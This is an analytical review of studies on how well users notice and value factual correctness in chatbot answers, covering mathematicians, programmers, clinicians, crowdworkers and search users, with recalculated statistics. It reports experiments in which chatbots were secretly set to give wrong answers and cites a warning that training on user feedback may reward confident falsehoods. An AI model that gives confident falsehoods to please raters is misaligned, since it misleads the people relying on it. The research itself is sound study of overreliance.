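Collins and colleagues asked volunteers before each problem how confident they were of solving it alone. Some with low confidence rated wrong replies as completely correct. William Hart, a number theorist among the co-authors, reviewed three such replies. One gave the wrong degree for a polynomial and a false conclusion based on it. Another included the false claim that a matrix had to equal its own transpose. Even experienced participants didn't check everything. One admitted afterwards to having often been too lazy to check long proofs, and discovered only in the final review that an estimate from the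 model was false.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that actual correctness affects helpfulness ratings only through what the rater believes. Then

correlation of helpfulness with actual correctness = 0.83 × correlation of perceived with actual correctness

If, for illustration, the volunteers' correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with a careful examiner's, the result would be 0.83 × 0.7, or about 0.58. Collins and colleagues recommend sending the conversations to outside evaluators, which would provide the actual correlation.

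The same limitation applies to a study of people who were not experts. In *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering* (Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues, 2021), 12 participants each supplied 28 questions, mostly from their own search histories. Each participant's set included 24 non-factoid questions, which call for an explanation, a comparison or advice rather than a single fact. Every question received one answer from another participant and one from Google's results page. The askers then rated how useful each answer was to them and how far they agreed with twelve statements about it, such as that it was correct or complete.

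For non-factoid questions, usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.60 with correctness, slightly below the 0.65 for both relevance and completeness. For factoid questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.53. Even these figures overstate what correctness contributed by itself, because askers who called an answer correct also tended to call it complete (0.65). A partial correlation estimates the link between usefulness and correctness among answers that are equally complete:

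(0.60 − 0.65 × 0.65) / √[(1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.65²)] ≈ 0.31

The same calculation for completeness, among equally correct answers, gives about 0.43. Askers may have cared more about completeness than correctness, or they may have found it easier to judge. A person can see whether an answer covers every part of their question, but people usually ask because they don't know the answer, which makes correctness harder to check.

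The difference between 0.60 and 0.83 could have causes other than expertise. A theorem has a clearer standard of correctness than a request for advice. CheckMate also put both scales on the same page, which encourages people to give matching ratings, whereas Cambazoglu and colleagues had askers judge one quality at a time and suggested a break after each. The 0.83 figure combines ratings from professors and undergraduates, so we can't tell from it whether the link is stronger among those who know more.

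Cambazoglu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the professors' forecasts about students. The people who wrote the answers estimated how useful the askers would find them, and their estimates correlated only 0.16 with the askers' own ratings.

### Programmers choosing between ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of one person giving both ratings by checking the correctness of ChatGPT's answers themselves and then asking programmers which answers they preferred. The questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Kabir and colleagues put 517 of these questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5, and kept the first reply to each without any follow-up. They compared the replies with the accepted human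 answers, official documentation and other sources.

They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary material in 77%. One false statement was enough to make an answer incorrect, and in some answers only a few lines were wrong. The most common errors were conceptual, meaning that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. When someone asked why the file upload area on a web page did not work, it gave advice about file paths, whereas the human answer suggested adding an identifier to the page's code. The audit judged ChatGPT's answers partly against the accepted human answers, so it doesn't show how often the human answers contained errors.

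For the preference study, Kabir and colleagues recruited 11 students and one software engineer, all with three to eight years of programming experience. The researchers drew eight questions from the audit, of which ChatGPT had answered five incorrectly and three correctly. Participants saw the ChatGPT answer and the human answer in the same format and random order, rated each, and chose one. They could run code, search Google and read documentation, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They had twenty minutes and could skip unfamiliar topics. Each participant rated answers to about five questions, for a total of 56 answer pairs.

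Participants generally preferred the more correct source, choosing the human answer 65.18% of the time. They also rated human answers higher for correctness (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5) and usefulness (4.21 against 3.42). In interviews, ten of the twelve called correctness the main factor in their choices. Some of this preference may have been for human authors, though, because participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time despite the matched formatting.

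In the study by Kabir and colleagues, participants overlooked the error in 39.34% of incorrect ChatGPT answers and so recognized it in about 61%. Seven participants said that thorough, readable explanations had persuaded them. The recognition rate doesn't account for correct answers that participants wrongly judged incorrect, so a reader who distrusted every answer would have scored 100%. The study also doesn't report how often participants who had noticed an error chose the ChatGPT answer anyway, so it provides little evidence of how much they valued correctness.

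Lack of time may explain many of the missed errors. The audit took about 216 hours of work for 517 answers, or 25 minutes each. The participants had about four minutes for each pair, including filling in the survey. Programmers in a hurry are probably closer to ordinary users than the auditors were, but they don't represent experts with time to check.

### How to read the 77% figure

In the study, 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were incorrect. Whether this means the programmers were drawn to wrong answers depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong. If 77% had been, people choosing without regard for correctness would have produced the same figure.

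Five of the eight answers were wrong (62.5%), but participants did not have to rate all eight, and Kabir and colleagues do not give the share of wrong answers, w, among the 56 pairs. Participants chose ChatGPT 34.82% of the time, so the chance that they chose it was 0.3482 × 0.7727 / w when it was wrong and 0.3482 × 0.2273 / (1 − w) when it was correct. The table shows the results for several values of w.

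| ChatGPT answers shown that were wrong | Chose ChatGPT when it was wrong | Chose ChatGPT when it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 16% |
| 62.5% | 43% | 21% |
| 77.3% | 35% | 35% |
| 85% | 32% | 53% |

At 62.5%, the programmers would have chosen ChatGPT twice as often when it was wrong as when it was correct, while at 85% they would have clearly preferred its correct answers. Even the 62.5% figure is weak evidence that errors attracted them. It implies that they chose ChatGPT about 15 times out of 35 when it was wrong and 4 or 5 times out of 21 when it was correct, a difference of less than two standard errors. Only three of the ChatGPT answers were correct, so a single clumsy one could have produced this difference. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent, because 77.27% equals 17 out of 22, but 34.82% of 56 is between 19 and 20.

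Kabir and colleagues report the overall preference as statistically significant, but 12 participants are too few to establish it firmly. If each person's choices are correlated at 0.3, the 56 choices are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. The 95% interval around 65% would then run from about 47% to 83%, which includes an even split.

The study also has little power to show whether expertise helps. Participants rated their familiarity with each topic, and Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity and missed errors, although six participants blamed their own lack of expertise. If participants saw 35 wrong answers, half of them on familiar topics, the miss rate would have to be something like 18% on familiar topics and 60% on unfamiliar ones to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Familiarity could therefore help a good deal without producing a significant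 result. The study does establish that people who program regularly, with documentation and a working code editor at hand, can still miss errors and prefer the answers that contain them.

Choosing between finished answers also differs from using a model to get work done. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers had 35 minutes to complete coding tasks with a model's help. How often they accepted its suggestions or copied its code matched how helpful they later said it was, but not necessarily how well they performed. Programmers completed the fewest tasks with the weakest models, but some sizeable differences in benchmark scores made hardly any difference to their performance.

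### Expert users and newer models

GPT-3.5's 52% error rate is a poor guide to current systems. Even in the original study, GPT-4 corrected 6 of 21 answers that GPT-3.5 got wrong. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) repeats the Stack Overflow comparison for hardware description languages, which engineers use to design circuits, with answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. Participants preferred the model's answer for readability 58.3% of the time and the accepted human answer 35.1% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 65.18% who preferred human answers in the earlier study, because that study measured overall preference, but readability clearly remains an advantage for the models.

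Doctors have judged fairly recent models on questions from their own work. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let 357 clinicians put questions to two randomly chosen models at a time in *MedArena*, and had collected 1,571 preferences by November 2025. The clinicians explained 153 of these choices. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy or clinical validity.

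This doesn't mean clinicians value detail over accuracy. When both answers are correct, accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, and this will happen more often as models improve. A count of stated reasons can't distinguish a clinician who saw no errors from one who missed them, and the site recorded preferences but not an independent judgment of which answer was right. Clinicians who cited accuracy gave the most specific explanations. One pointed out that a model had invented a feature in an image of diseased brain tissue.

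Mathematicians, too, now have much stronger models to judge. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, notes that Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription in an interview published in December 2025, but reported by August 2026 that the leading models surpassed him on some tasks. Some mathematicians still complain about correct but tedious replies, as they did with the models of 2023. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), some find AI-generated proofs hard to interpret and say that they dwell on trivial details.

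Better models would probably weaken the correlation between correctness and helpfulness even if mathematicians' standards stayed the same. If nearly every proof is correct, correctness can no longer explain why people like some proofs more than others. Suppose that the relation between the two ratings stays as it was in 2023, with the same scatter around it, but that correctness ratings vary half as much. The correlation becomes

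(0.83 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.83² + 0.83² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.60

A lower figure for today's models would therefore not show that mathematicians had stopped caring whether proofs were right.

Experts can also value correctness without looking for errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tested a system that answered questions about scholarly papers. Most preferred that it admit its limits rather than attempt an unreliable answer. But when it supplied full citations, only one expert in ten checked them without prompting, and the others found the incorrect citations by accident.

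## Errors that users are not told about

In the studies of experts, researchers relied on the models' own mistakes and had to identify the wrong answers afterwards. An experimenter can instead add an error to an answer without telling the participants who see it, and give other participants a correct version. If both groups respond the same way, those who saw the error probably missed it, so these experiments measure recognition (r).

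### Correct and incorrect versions of the same answer

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, ran two such studies on Mechanical Turk. The first, the answerability study, used ten questions from TREC collections on conversational search, such as how often to run to lose weight. They chose questions answered in only some of the five most relevant passages, because systems tend to invent material when the passages don't contain enough information.

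Łajewska and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarize the passages, then edited the summaries by hand to produce the answers. Each question had a correct answer and an incorrect one, and each was shown both with and without a link to a source. The linked source supported the correct answer but not the incorrect one. One question asked how to combine hiking in high mountains with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommends Mendoza in Argentina. The incorrect one recommends the Penedès region of Catalonia and praises its Malbec, which Penedès does not produce, and links to a real page about wine tours there. Other errors swapped a number or a name, or reversed a statement. The researchers meant the errors to be easy to detect.

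Each worker read ten questions with one answer each, so nobody could find an error by comparing versions. After each answer, workers picked the best summary from three sentences, which showed that they had read the answer, and said how familiar they were with the topic. They then rated the answer's factual correctness and their confidence in its accuracy on four-point scales, and gave their overall satisfaction. A first run with 36 workers had little statistical power, so Łajewska and colleagues recruited 60 more, for a total of 960 sets of ratings.

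Łajewska and colleagues examined the ratings with a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the average ratings of the versions differ by more than people's disagreement about the same version would explain. The analysis estimates the effects of correctness and the link separately and checks whether one depends on the other. They report no significant effect of either on any of the ratings. For satisfaction, the p-value was 0.306 for correctness and 0.394 for the link. The unsupportive links appeared only with incorrect text, so the study didn't test how workers would react to an unsupportive link under a correct answer.

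### What a null effect can mean with ten questions

Suppose, for illustration, that ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With 480 ratings of correct versions and 480 of incorrect ones, the standard error of the difference is

0.8 × √(1/480 + 1/480) ≈ 0.05

and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 0.14 points. If noticing an error takes two points off a worker's rating, an average drop of 0.14 requires only 7% of workers to notice. For these ten questions, then, a null effect suggests that very few workers noticed the errors and marked the answers down for them.

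The study provides weaker evidence about questions in general than about the ten it tested. The effect of the planted errors varied significantly between questions, so workers may have marked some incorrect answers down and rated others as highly as the correct versions, or higher. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error becomes √(0.4²/10 + 0.05²), or about 0.14. The study would then need an average drop of about 0.38 points to detect an effect, which corresponds to 19% of workers noticing the errors. The 60 extra workers did little to reduce this uncertainty because they rated the same ten questions.

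Workers may also have noticed errors without showing it. Most ratings were threes and fours, and someone with a vague doubt may still have given a three. Workers were paid $3 for an expected 25 minutes or so of work, which is about two and a half minutes per answer including the survey, and received nothing extra for catching a mistake. Most said they knew little about the topics, and those who knew more were not detectably better at telling the versions apart.

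### Satisfaction and diversity of viewpoints

The second study, with 27 workers, used broader questions, such as how the Watergate scandal affected Richard Nixon's legacy. One version of the answer covers both the damage to his reputation and its partial recovery, another mentions his achievements but dwells on the scandal, and a third covers only the scandal. Doctoral students who had read the sources checked whether the versions differed as intended, and Łajewska and colleagues dropped two of the twelve questions as a result.

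Here, workers did rate the more diverse answers higher for diversity, balance and satisfaction, even though the study collected only 270 sets of ratings. The effects were small to medium. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is mostly associated with diversity and not factual correctness.

That fairly describes how the versions affected satisfaction, but it doesn't mean that workers cared more about diversity than correctness. In the answerability study, satisfaction correlated at 0.63 with perceived correctness, not far below its 0.72 correlation with perceived diversity in the other study. Like the mathematicians, workers liked answers they believed, but their beliefs had little to do with whether the answers were true. One-sidedness and incompleteness are also easier to notice than a false statement, since nothing in the text reveals that Penedès produces no Malbec. The two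 studies used different people and questions, so nobody had to choose between a diverse answer with an error and a narrow answer without one.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Other experiments record what people do with a wrong answer instead of how they rate it. In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten.

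Of these participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

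So they rejected 7.3% of the right answers and 20.2% of the wrong ones. Assume that people reject every answer they recognize as wrong, and reject the rest as often as they reject right answers. Then

r = (0.202 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 0.14

On this estimate, participants recognized about one wrong answer in seven. The programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers seemed to catch far more, but their task included rating correctness.

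The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because the planted answer was a mistake that people often make unaided. Participants without the chatbot answered only 45.8% of the questions correctly. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 71.0% on questions where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong, which is 14.3 points below that of people working alone. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. Assuming that it had no effect on the others, its wrong advice caused a net loss of about 27 correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528). In most of the remaining consultations, the participant would have been wrong anyway or rejected the advice.

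Participants with the chatbot were more confident than those without it, averaging 77.0 against 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers.

### Questions chosen because the model fails

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made the advice almost always wrong by asking about films' visual details that people rarely describe online, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, named a Fiat 500 as the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, when she drives a Toyota Aygo. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were each asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

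In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers, and the gap widened to 44% versus 3%. The last three experiments also measured correctness. When correct answers earned nothing, participants were right on 27.5% of questions without AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment asked about confidence, which rose with AI from an average of 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

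Participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. Many of those answers were probably guesses, however, because the scoring was generous. Green, brown or blue counted as correct for the turtle, and "a car" was enough for the Toyota.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped declining, because the advice was usually wrong. This goes too far, since the participants didn't know that the questions had been picked to defeat the model. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has a reason to trust it about a film they haven't seen. The experiments show how people behave when such trust is misplaced, but they don't show that the trust was unreasonable given what the participants knew.

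### How pay changed behavior

In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These participants were told the rules once, at the start, in the third experiment, and with every question in the last two. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it.

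| Experiment and measure | No AI, no pay | No AI, pay | AI, no pay | AI, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request: correct (%) | 28 | 33 | 10 | 17 |
| Advice on request: declined (%) | 17 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| On request, pay reminders: correct (%) | 28 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| On request, pay reminders: declined (%) | 32 | 41 | 2 | 8 |
| Automatic advice, pay reminders: correct (%) | 27 | 27 | 7 | 14 |
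| Automatic advice, pay reminders: declined (%) | 35 | 39 | 1 | 7 |

Pay made people with AI more accurate each time it was tested, but they were still much less accurate than people without AI. They also asked for advice less often. In the experiment with reminders, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked answers up elsewhere. Looking answers up probably doesn't explain the gains in the last two experiments, because people without AI could have done the same, and pay did not raise their accuracy. More likely, people who stood to lose money disregarded more of the bad advice.

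Under these rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with advice on request and reminders, paid participants with AI got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. That works out to an average loss of six cents per question, or 36 cents over the six questions. By the same calculation, paid participants without AI lost about three cents in total. Pay raised the share of declined questions by similar amounts with and without AI, which did not support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken this effect.

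Shaw and Nave offered more and found a larger effect. In their third experiment, with 450 people online, half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so its members had not simply become suspicious of every answer. By the formula used above, recognition was about 9% without pay and feedback and 37% with them.

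The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, which also taught people that the chatbot made mistakes. People given both also put more effort into the questions in general. On the one question each participant answered without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% with pay and feedback and 42.4% without. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 45.5% with pay and feedback and 30.7% without. Accuracy with wrong advice was therefore 19 percentage points below unaided accuracy in the first group and 12 points below in the second, but this comparison is imprecise because each person answered only one unaided question.

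### Error rates outside the experiment

None of these figures measures how often users of an ordinary chatbot end up with wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that would produce wrong advice, so the 9.2% accuracy applies only to such cases. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models got the one about Monica's car wrong but often answered the others correctly.

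To estimate the overall effect of a chatbot, we also need its error rate and the benefit of its correct answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If e is the share of questions on which the chatbot is wrong,

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × 25.2 − e × 14.3

At the experiment's error rate of 50%, access to the chatbot raises accuracy by about 5 points. At an error rate of 5%, access raises accuracy by 23 points, and access lowers accuracy only when the error rate is above 64%. Whether the harm from wrong answers outweighs the benefit from correct ones also depends on the task. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and correct ones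 did not significantly improve it.

The formula also assumes that people use the chatbot in the same way whatever its error rate, but people have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this one in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. Their 917 participants answered three rounds of questions about short online videos, and some of them used an assistant that had access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible false answers in the third.

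When participants answered questions about parts of the video they had not watched, their accuracy dropped to around 20%, about 30 points below that of people who had not watched those parts either but had no assistant. For parts they had watched, the loss was only 5 to 9 points. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 throughout. Participants chose what to watch, so differences in how careful they were may explain some of the gap. Even so, the gap suggests that people recognize errors much better when they have seen the evidence themselves.

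### Reliance and preference

People rely on a system when they take its answer as their own. Preferring an answer means choosing it over an alternative. Shaw and Nave's participants saw one answer from one chatbot, and their only alternative was what they could work out themselves. People can also rely on a system without liking it, as when a driver in an unfamiliar city follows a navigation app they find irritating, and someone who loves a chatbot may still check everything it tells them.

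Reliance is also weak evidence of how much users value correctness. Participants have no reason to submit an answer they know is false, so those who submit a wrong answer have nearly always failed to recognize the error. To measure how much they value correctness, a study has to tell them about the error. Following an answer doesn't show that people wanted the advice, either. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants declined to answer about as rarely when the advice appeared unasked as when they had to request it.

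*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) measured both reliance and preference in an experiment from the first months of AI search. Ninety people compared five pairs of cars, deciding which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

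On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate. On the fifth, 93% of the search engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group. Nobody in the AI group who received a wrong figure queried it again. Yet the AI group rated the experience at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 in the search engine group, and both groups rated the reliability of their results about the same.

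Users' preference diverged from correctness on the fifth pair, but their ratings covered all five. The AI tool was just as accurate for most of the session, and it took about half the time (1.6 minutes per decision, compared with 3.4). The users also seem not to have known about the error, so it could not have lowered their ratings of the tool.

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a partial warning in a second experiment with 120 people. The tool highlighted in red any figure to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less. On the pair where the model tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly with no highlighting, 53% with red highlighting only, and 58% when confident figures were also highlighted in green. Most of the improvement came from people who asked again after seeing a red figure. Highlighting did not raise average ratings of the experience, which were 4.2 with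 none, 3.9 with red only and 3.7 with both colors. The differences were not significant, but with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest dislike of the warnings.

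## Choosing a falsehood that is labelled as false

Experiments with disclosed errors test valuation (q), the weight that participants give to correctness once they know about an error, while those with undisclosed errors test recognition (r). *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) describes four experiments with disclosed errors and 300 participants in total. It reports that 61% of users prefer an answer with its falsehoods unmarked and that 69% prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of not knowing.

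These figures seem to show that many people care little about correctness, even when they can't have missed the error, but that interpretation depends on what else the participants could choose.

### The four experiments

In experiments A and B, participants saw two versions of an answer that mixed true and false sentences, one with the true and false sentences marked and one without marks, and chose the version they preferred. In C and D, they chose between a confident false answer and an admission of ignorance from the model. In B and D, they also answered a verification question about whether statements were true, and had to wait thirty seconds if they got it wrong.

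Each participant made five choices.

| Experiment | Options | Verification question | People | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Marked or unmarked text | No | 74 | 370 | 60.1% chose unmarked |
| B | Marked or unmarked text | Yes | 75 | 375 | 51% chose unmarked |
| C | Falsehood or "I don't know" | No | 71 | 355 | 69.6% chose the falsehood |
| D | Falsehood or "I don't know" | Yes | 80 | 400 | 68.25% chose the falsehood |

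The same participants said they wanted accuracy from language models. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues find the contrast surprising and warn that training models on user feedback may encourage falsehoods.

The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem. A person who wants accurate answers can still prefer a falsehood to "I don't know", because neither reply gives them what they asked for. In A and B, the two versions contain the same errors, so a person who wants accuracy cannot choose a more accurate one. People also tend to give respectable answers to general questions about what they value, so their stated wish for accuracy is weak evidence too.

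### Five choices from each person

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues tested their results with a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with an even split. For n choices between two options, with a share p choosing one of them, the statistic is

χ² = n(2p − 1)²

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes that all the choices are independent, although each person supplied five. Dividing χ² by the design effect corrects for this. With five choices per person, the design effect reaches its maximum of 5 when everyone chooses the same way every time, so that 355 choices carry no more information than 71. The next table recalculates the statistic from the published percentages.

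| Experiment | χ² if choices are independent | χ² if one person's choices correlate at 0.3 | χ² if one person's choices are all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.1 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| C | 54.6 | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| D | 53.3 | 24.2 | 10.7 |

The preference for the falsehood in C and D remains significant even under the harshest correction. If each of the 71 people in C had made only one choice, the 95% interval would still run from about 59% to 80%. The preference for unmarked text in A stops being significant once the correlation exceeds about 0.73. That would be high for most tasks, but the correlation could plausibly be that high here because disliking marked-up text is a matter of taste, and someone who finds the marks ugly in one answer will probably find them ugly in the others.

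The correction accounts only for clustering by person, but choices also cluster by question. People may find "I don't know" more acceptable as an answer to some questions than to others.

The effect of the verification question is even less certain. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues report that both preferences decreased slightly when participants had to judge what was true. In the choice between C and D, the share fell by 1.35 percentage points, less than half a standard error. In the choice between A and B, it fell by 9 points, which is significant if the choices are independent but not if one person's choices correlate above about 0.16. This comparison doesn't establish that marks become more attractive when people need them, although that may well be true.

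The breakdown by gender is unreliable. For C, the table and the text disagree about whether men or women chose the falsehood more often, apparently because the table's rows are swapped. The counts for D do not add up. As of February 2026, the preprint's public record listed only the original version from December 2024, with no correction or journal publication. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' headline percentages don't depend on the gender table.

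### A falsehood or no answer at all

C and D leave out the correct answer. For the question about vice presidents who resigned, an experiment of this kind would offer "Richard Nixon", which participants know to be false, and "I don't know", but not the correct answer, John C. Calhoun.

Suppose a user values a correct answer at 1, an admission of not knowing at 0 and a known falsehood at f. Choosing the falsehood in C shows only that f is above 0. How much the user values correctness depends on the gap between f and 1, which C doesn't measure. A user with f = 0.1 and a user with f = 0.9 both choose the falsehood, though the first cares much more about getting the right answer.

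There are ordinary reasons for f to be a little above zero. A reply that names Nixon may mention the dates of his presidency or the scandal that ended it, which gives the user something to search for. Knowing that an answer is false also rules out one possibility, which "I don't know" does not do. Some participants may have judged which reply seemed to come from a more capable system. Others may have paid little attention to whether the answer was false. D's verification question should have made that harder, but the share choosing the falsehood hardly changed.

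A direct test of whether users value correctness would pair an informative true answer with an equally long and fluent false one and tell participants which was which. None of the four experiments includes this condition. If 70% still chose the falsehood, users would be indifferent to correctness. Nothing in C or D makes that result likely.

The admission of not knowing could also have been more useful. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) studied questions that rest on a false assumption, such as the question in the title. Google's search engine answered it with Thomas Edison, who was not a linguist. Another user asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy, but Mars has none because it is not publicly traded. They estimate that assumptions the source document does not support explain about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, a collection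 of real search queries.

They took 100 such questions and wrote or collected four replies to each. For a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, the replies were:

- a bare statement that the question is unanswerable
- a statement that it is unanswerable because nobody could verify that the squirrel is for sale anywhere
- a statement that it is unanswerable because the squirrel grows to 20 centimetres and has a membrane for gliding
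- an answer from a system that searched the whole of Wikipedia, which was about a gnome and eBay

The reply about the gliding membrane controls for length. If people simply liked longer replies with some relevant facts, they would like this one as much as the reply that points out the false assumption. Five raters on Google's internal crowdsourcing platform compared every pair of replies to every question and could also call both good or both bad. They preferred the reply that pointed out the false assumption to each of the other three, with the widest margin over the bare statement.

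This result changes how to read C. People who reject "I don't know" may be rejecting an uninformative reply, and they might accept an abstention that explains what is wrong with the question or what the system could not confirm. Kim and colleagues' raters even preferred the explanation to an attempted answer. However, many of the attempted answers were probably easy to reject because they were irrelevant, such as a passage about a gnome in response to a question about squirrels. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, by contrast, used plausible falsehoods.

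The two studies also have opposite statistical weaknesses. Kim and colleagues used many questions but only five raters, who each made 100 choices for every pair of reply types. If one rater's choices correlate at only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and 500 choices give about as much information as 46 independent ones. Their result is therefore stronger evidence of what these raters prefer across many questions than of what users in general prefer.

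Current models seldom give the kind of reply that the raters liked. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined questions that leave out whom or what they refer to. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 (5.7%) first stated an assumption or noted the missing context. Otherwise the models either asked for clarification or answered as though nothing were missing.

### Marks on the text

The marks in A and B show which sentences are false, but they also change how the answer looks, so a reader may choose the plain version because it is easier to read. To separate the two effects, an experiment could mark something unrelated to truth, such as which sentences contain a date. If 60% of people preferred plain text to those marks as well, the result in A would not be evidence of how people respond to falsehoods.

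Participants also risked little by choosing the unmarked version. They saw both versions, so they could learn from the marks which sentences were false and then pick the cleaner-looking copy. An ordinary user who turns the marks off doesn't see them first. In a better test, people would choose a format for their next ten questions before they knew which answers contained errors.

Instead of marking a doubtful sentence, designers can remove it or make it vaguer. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared a plain answer with four ways of using an estimate of how factual each part was: highlighting the less factual parts, highlighting the more factual parts, removing the less factual parts, or making them vaguer. In this experiment with 148 people, removing the less factual parts or making them vaguer led to more trust than the other treatments, and participants thought the answers were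 just as good.

Someone who prefers unmarked text in A may therefore want the false sentences removed, which was not an option. Removing them would make the answer more correct without changing its appearance. The risk is that a system may wrongly judge a true sentence to be doubtful. Readers can check that sentence if it is highlighted, but not if it has been removed.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. The red and green highlighting in the car-buying experiment showed the model's confidence, but the marks in A and B showed what was true, which few real systems could do.

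### Ratings before and after people learn the truth

Warren and colleagues compared what people think of an answer before and after they learn whether it is correct. Each of 5,151 American adults, all regular AI users, saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. In half of the design, the chatbot's answer was wrong. The errors included advice to water the snake plant every day and multiplying force by mass instead of dividing.

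Some screenshots had no indicator of factuality, and others showed a confidence label, a percentage, icons for sources, or icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the chatbot, learned on the next screen whether its answer was right, and then rated their trust and overall impression again.

Before the disclosure, correct answers scored 3.78 for perceived accuracy on a five-point scale and incorrect ones 3.63. Trust differed even less, by 0.08 standard deviations. After the disclosure, trust differed by 1.9 standard deviations and overall impression by 2.4. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a person shown a correct answer would have trusted the chatbot more than a person shown a wrong one about 52% of the time before the disclosure and 91% after it.

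The first ratings fit the experiments with undisclosed errors, which people mostly missed. People gave the second ratings knowing that the answer was wrong, so those ratings are evidence about how much people value correctness. They marked the chatbot down sharply, which suggests the opposite of Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' headline finding.

The disclosure probably exaggerates the effect. Participants read that the answer was incorrect and then had to rate the chatbot again "knowing that" it was, which comes close to asking them to lower the score. They had seen only one answer, so they had no other basis for their rating, and they didn't have to act on the advice. Still, the differences were around two standard deviations, so the true effect could be much smaller and still be substantial.

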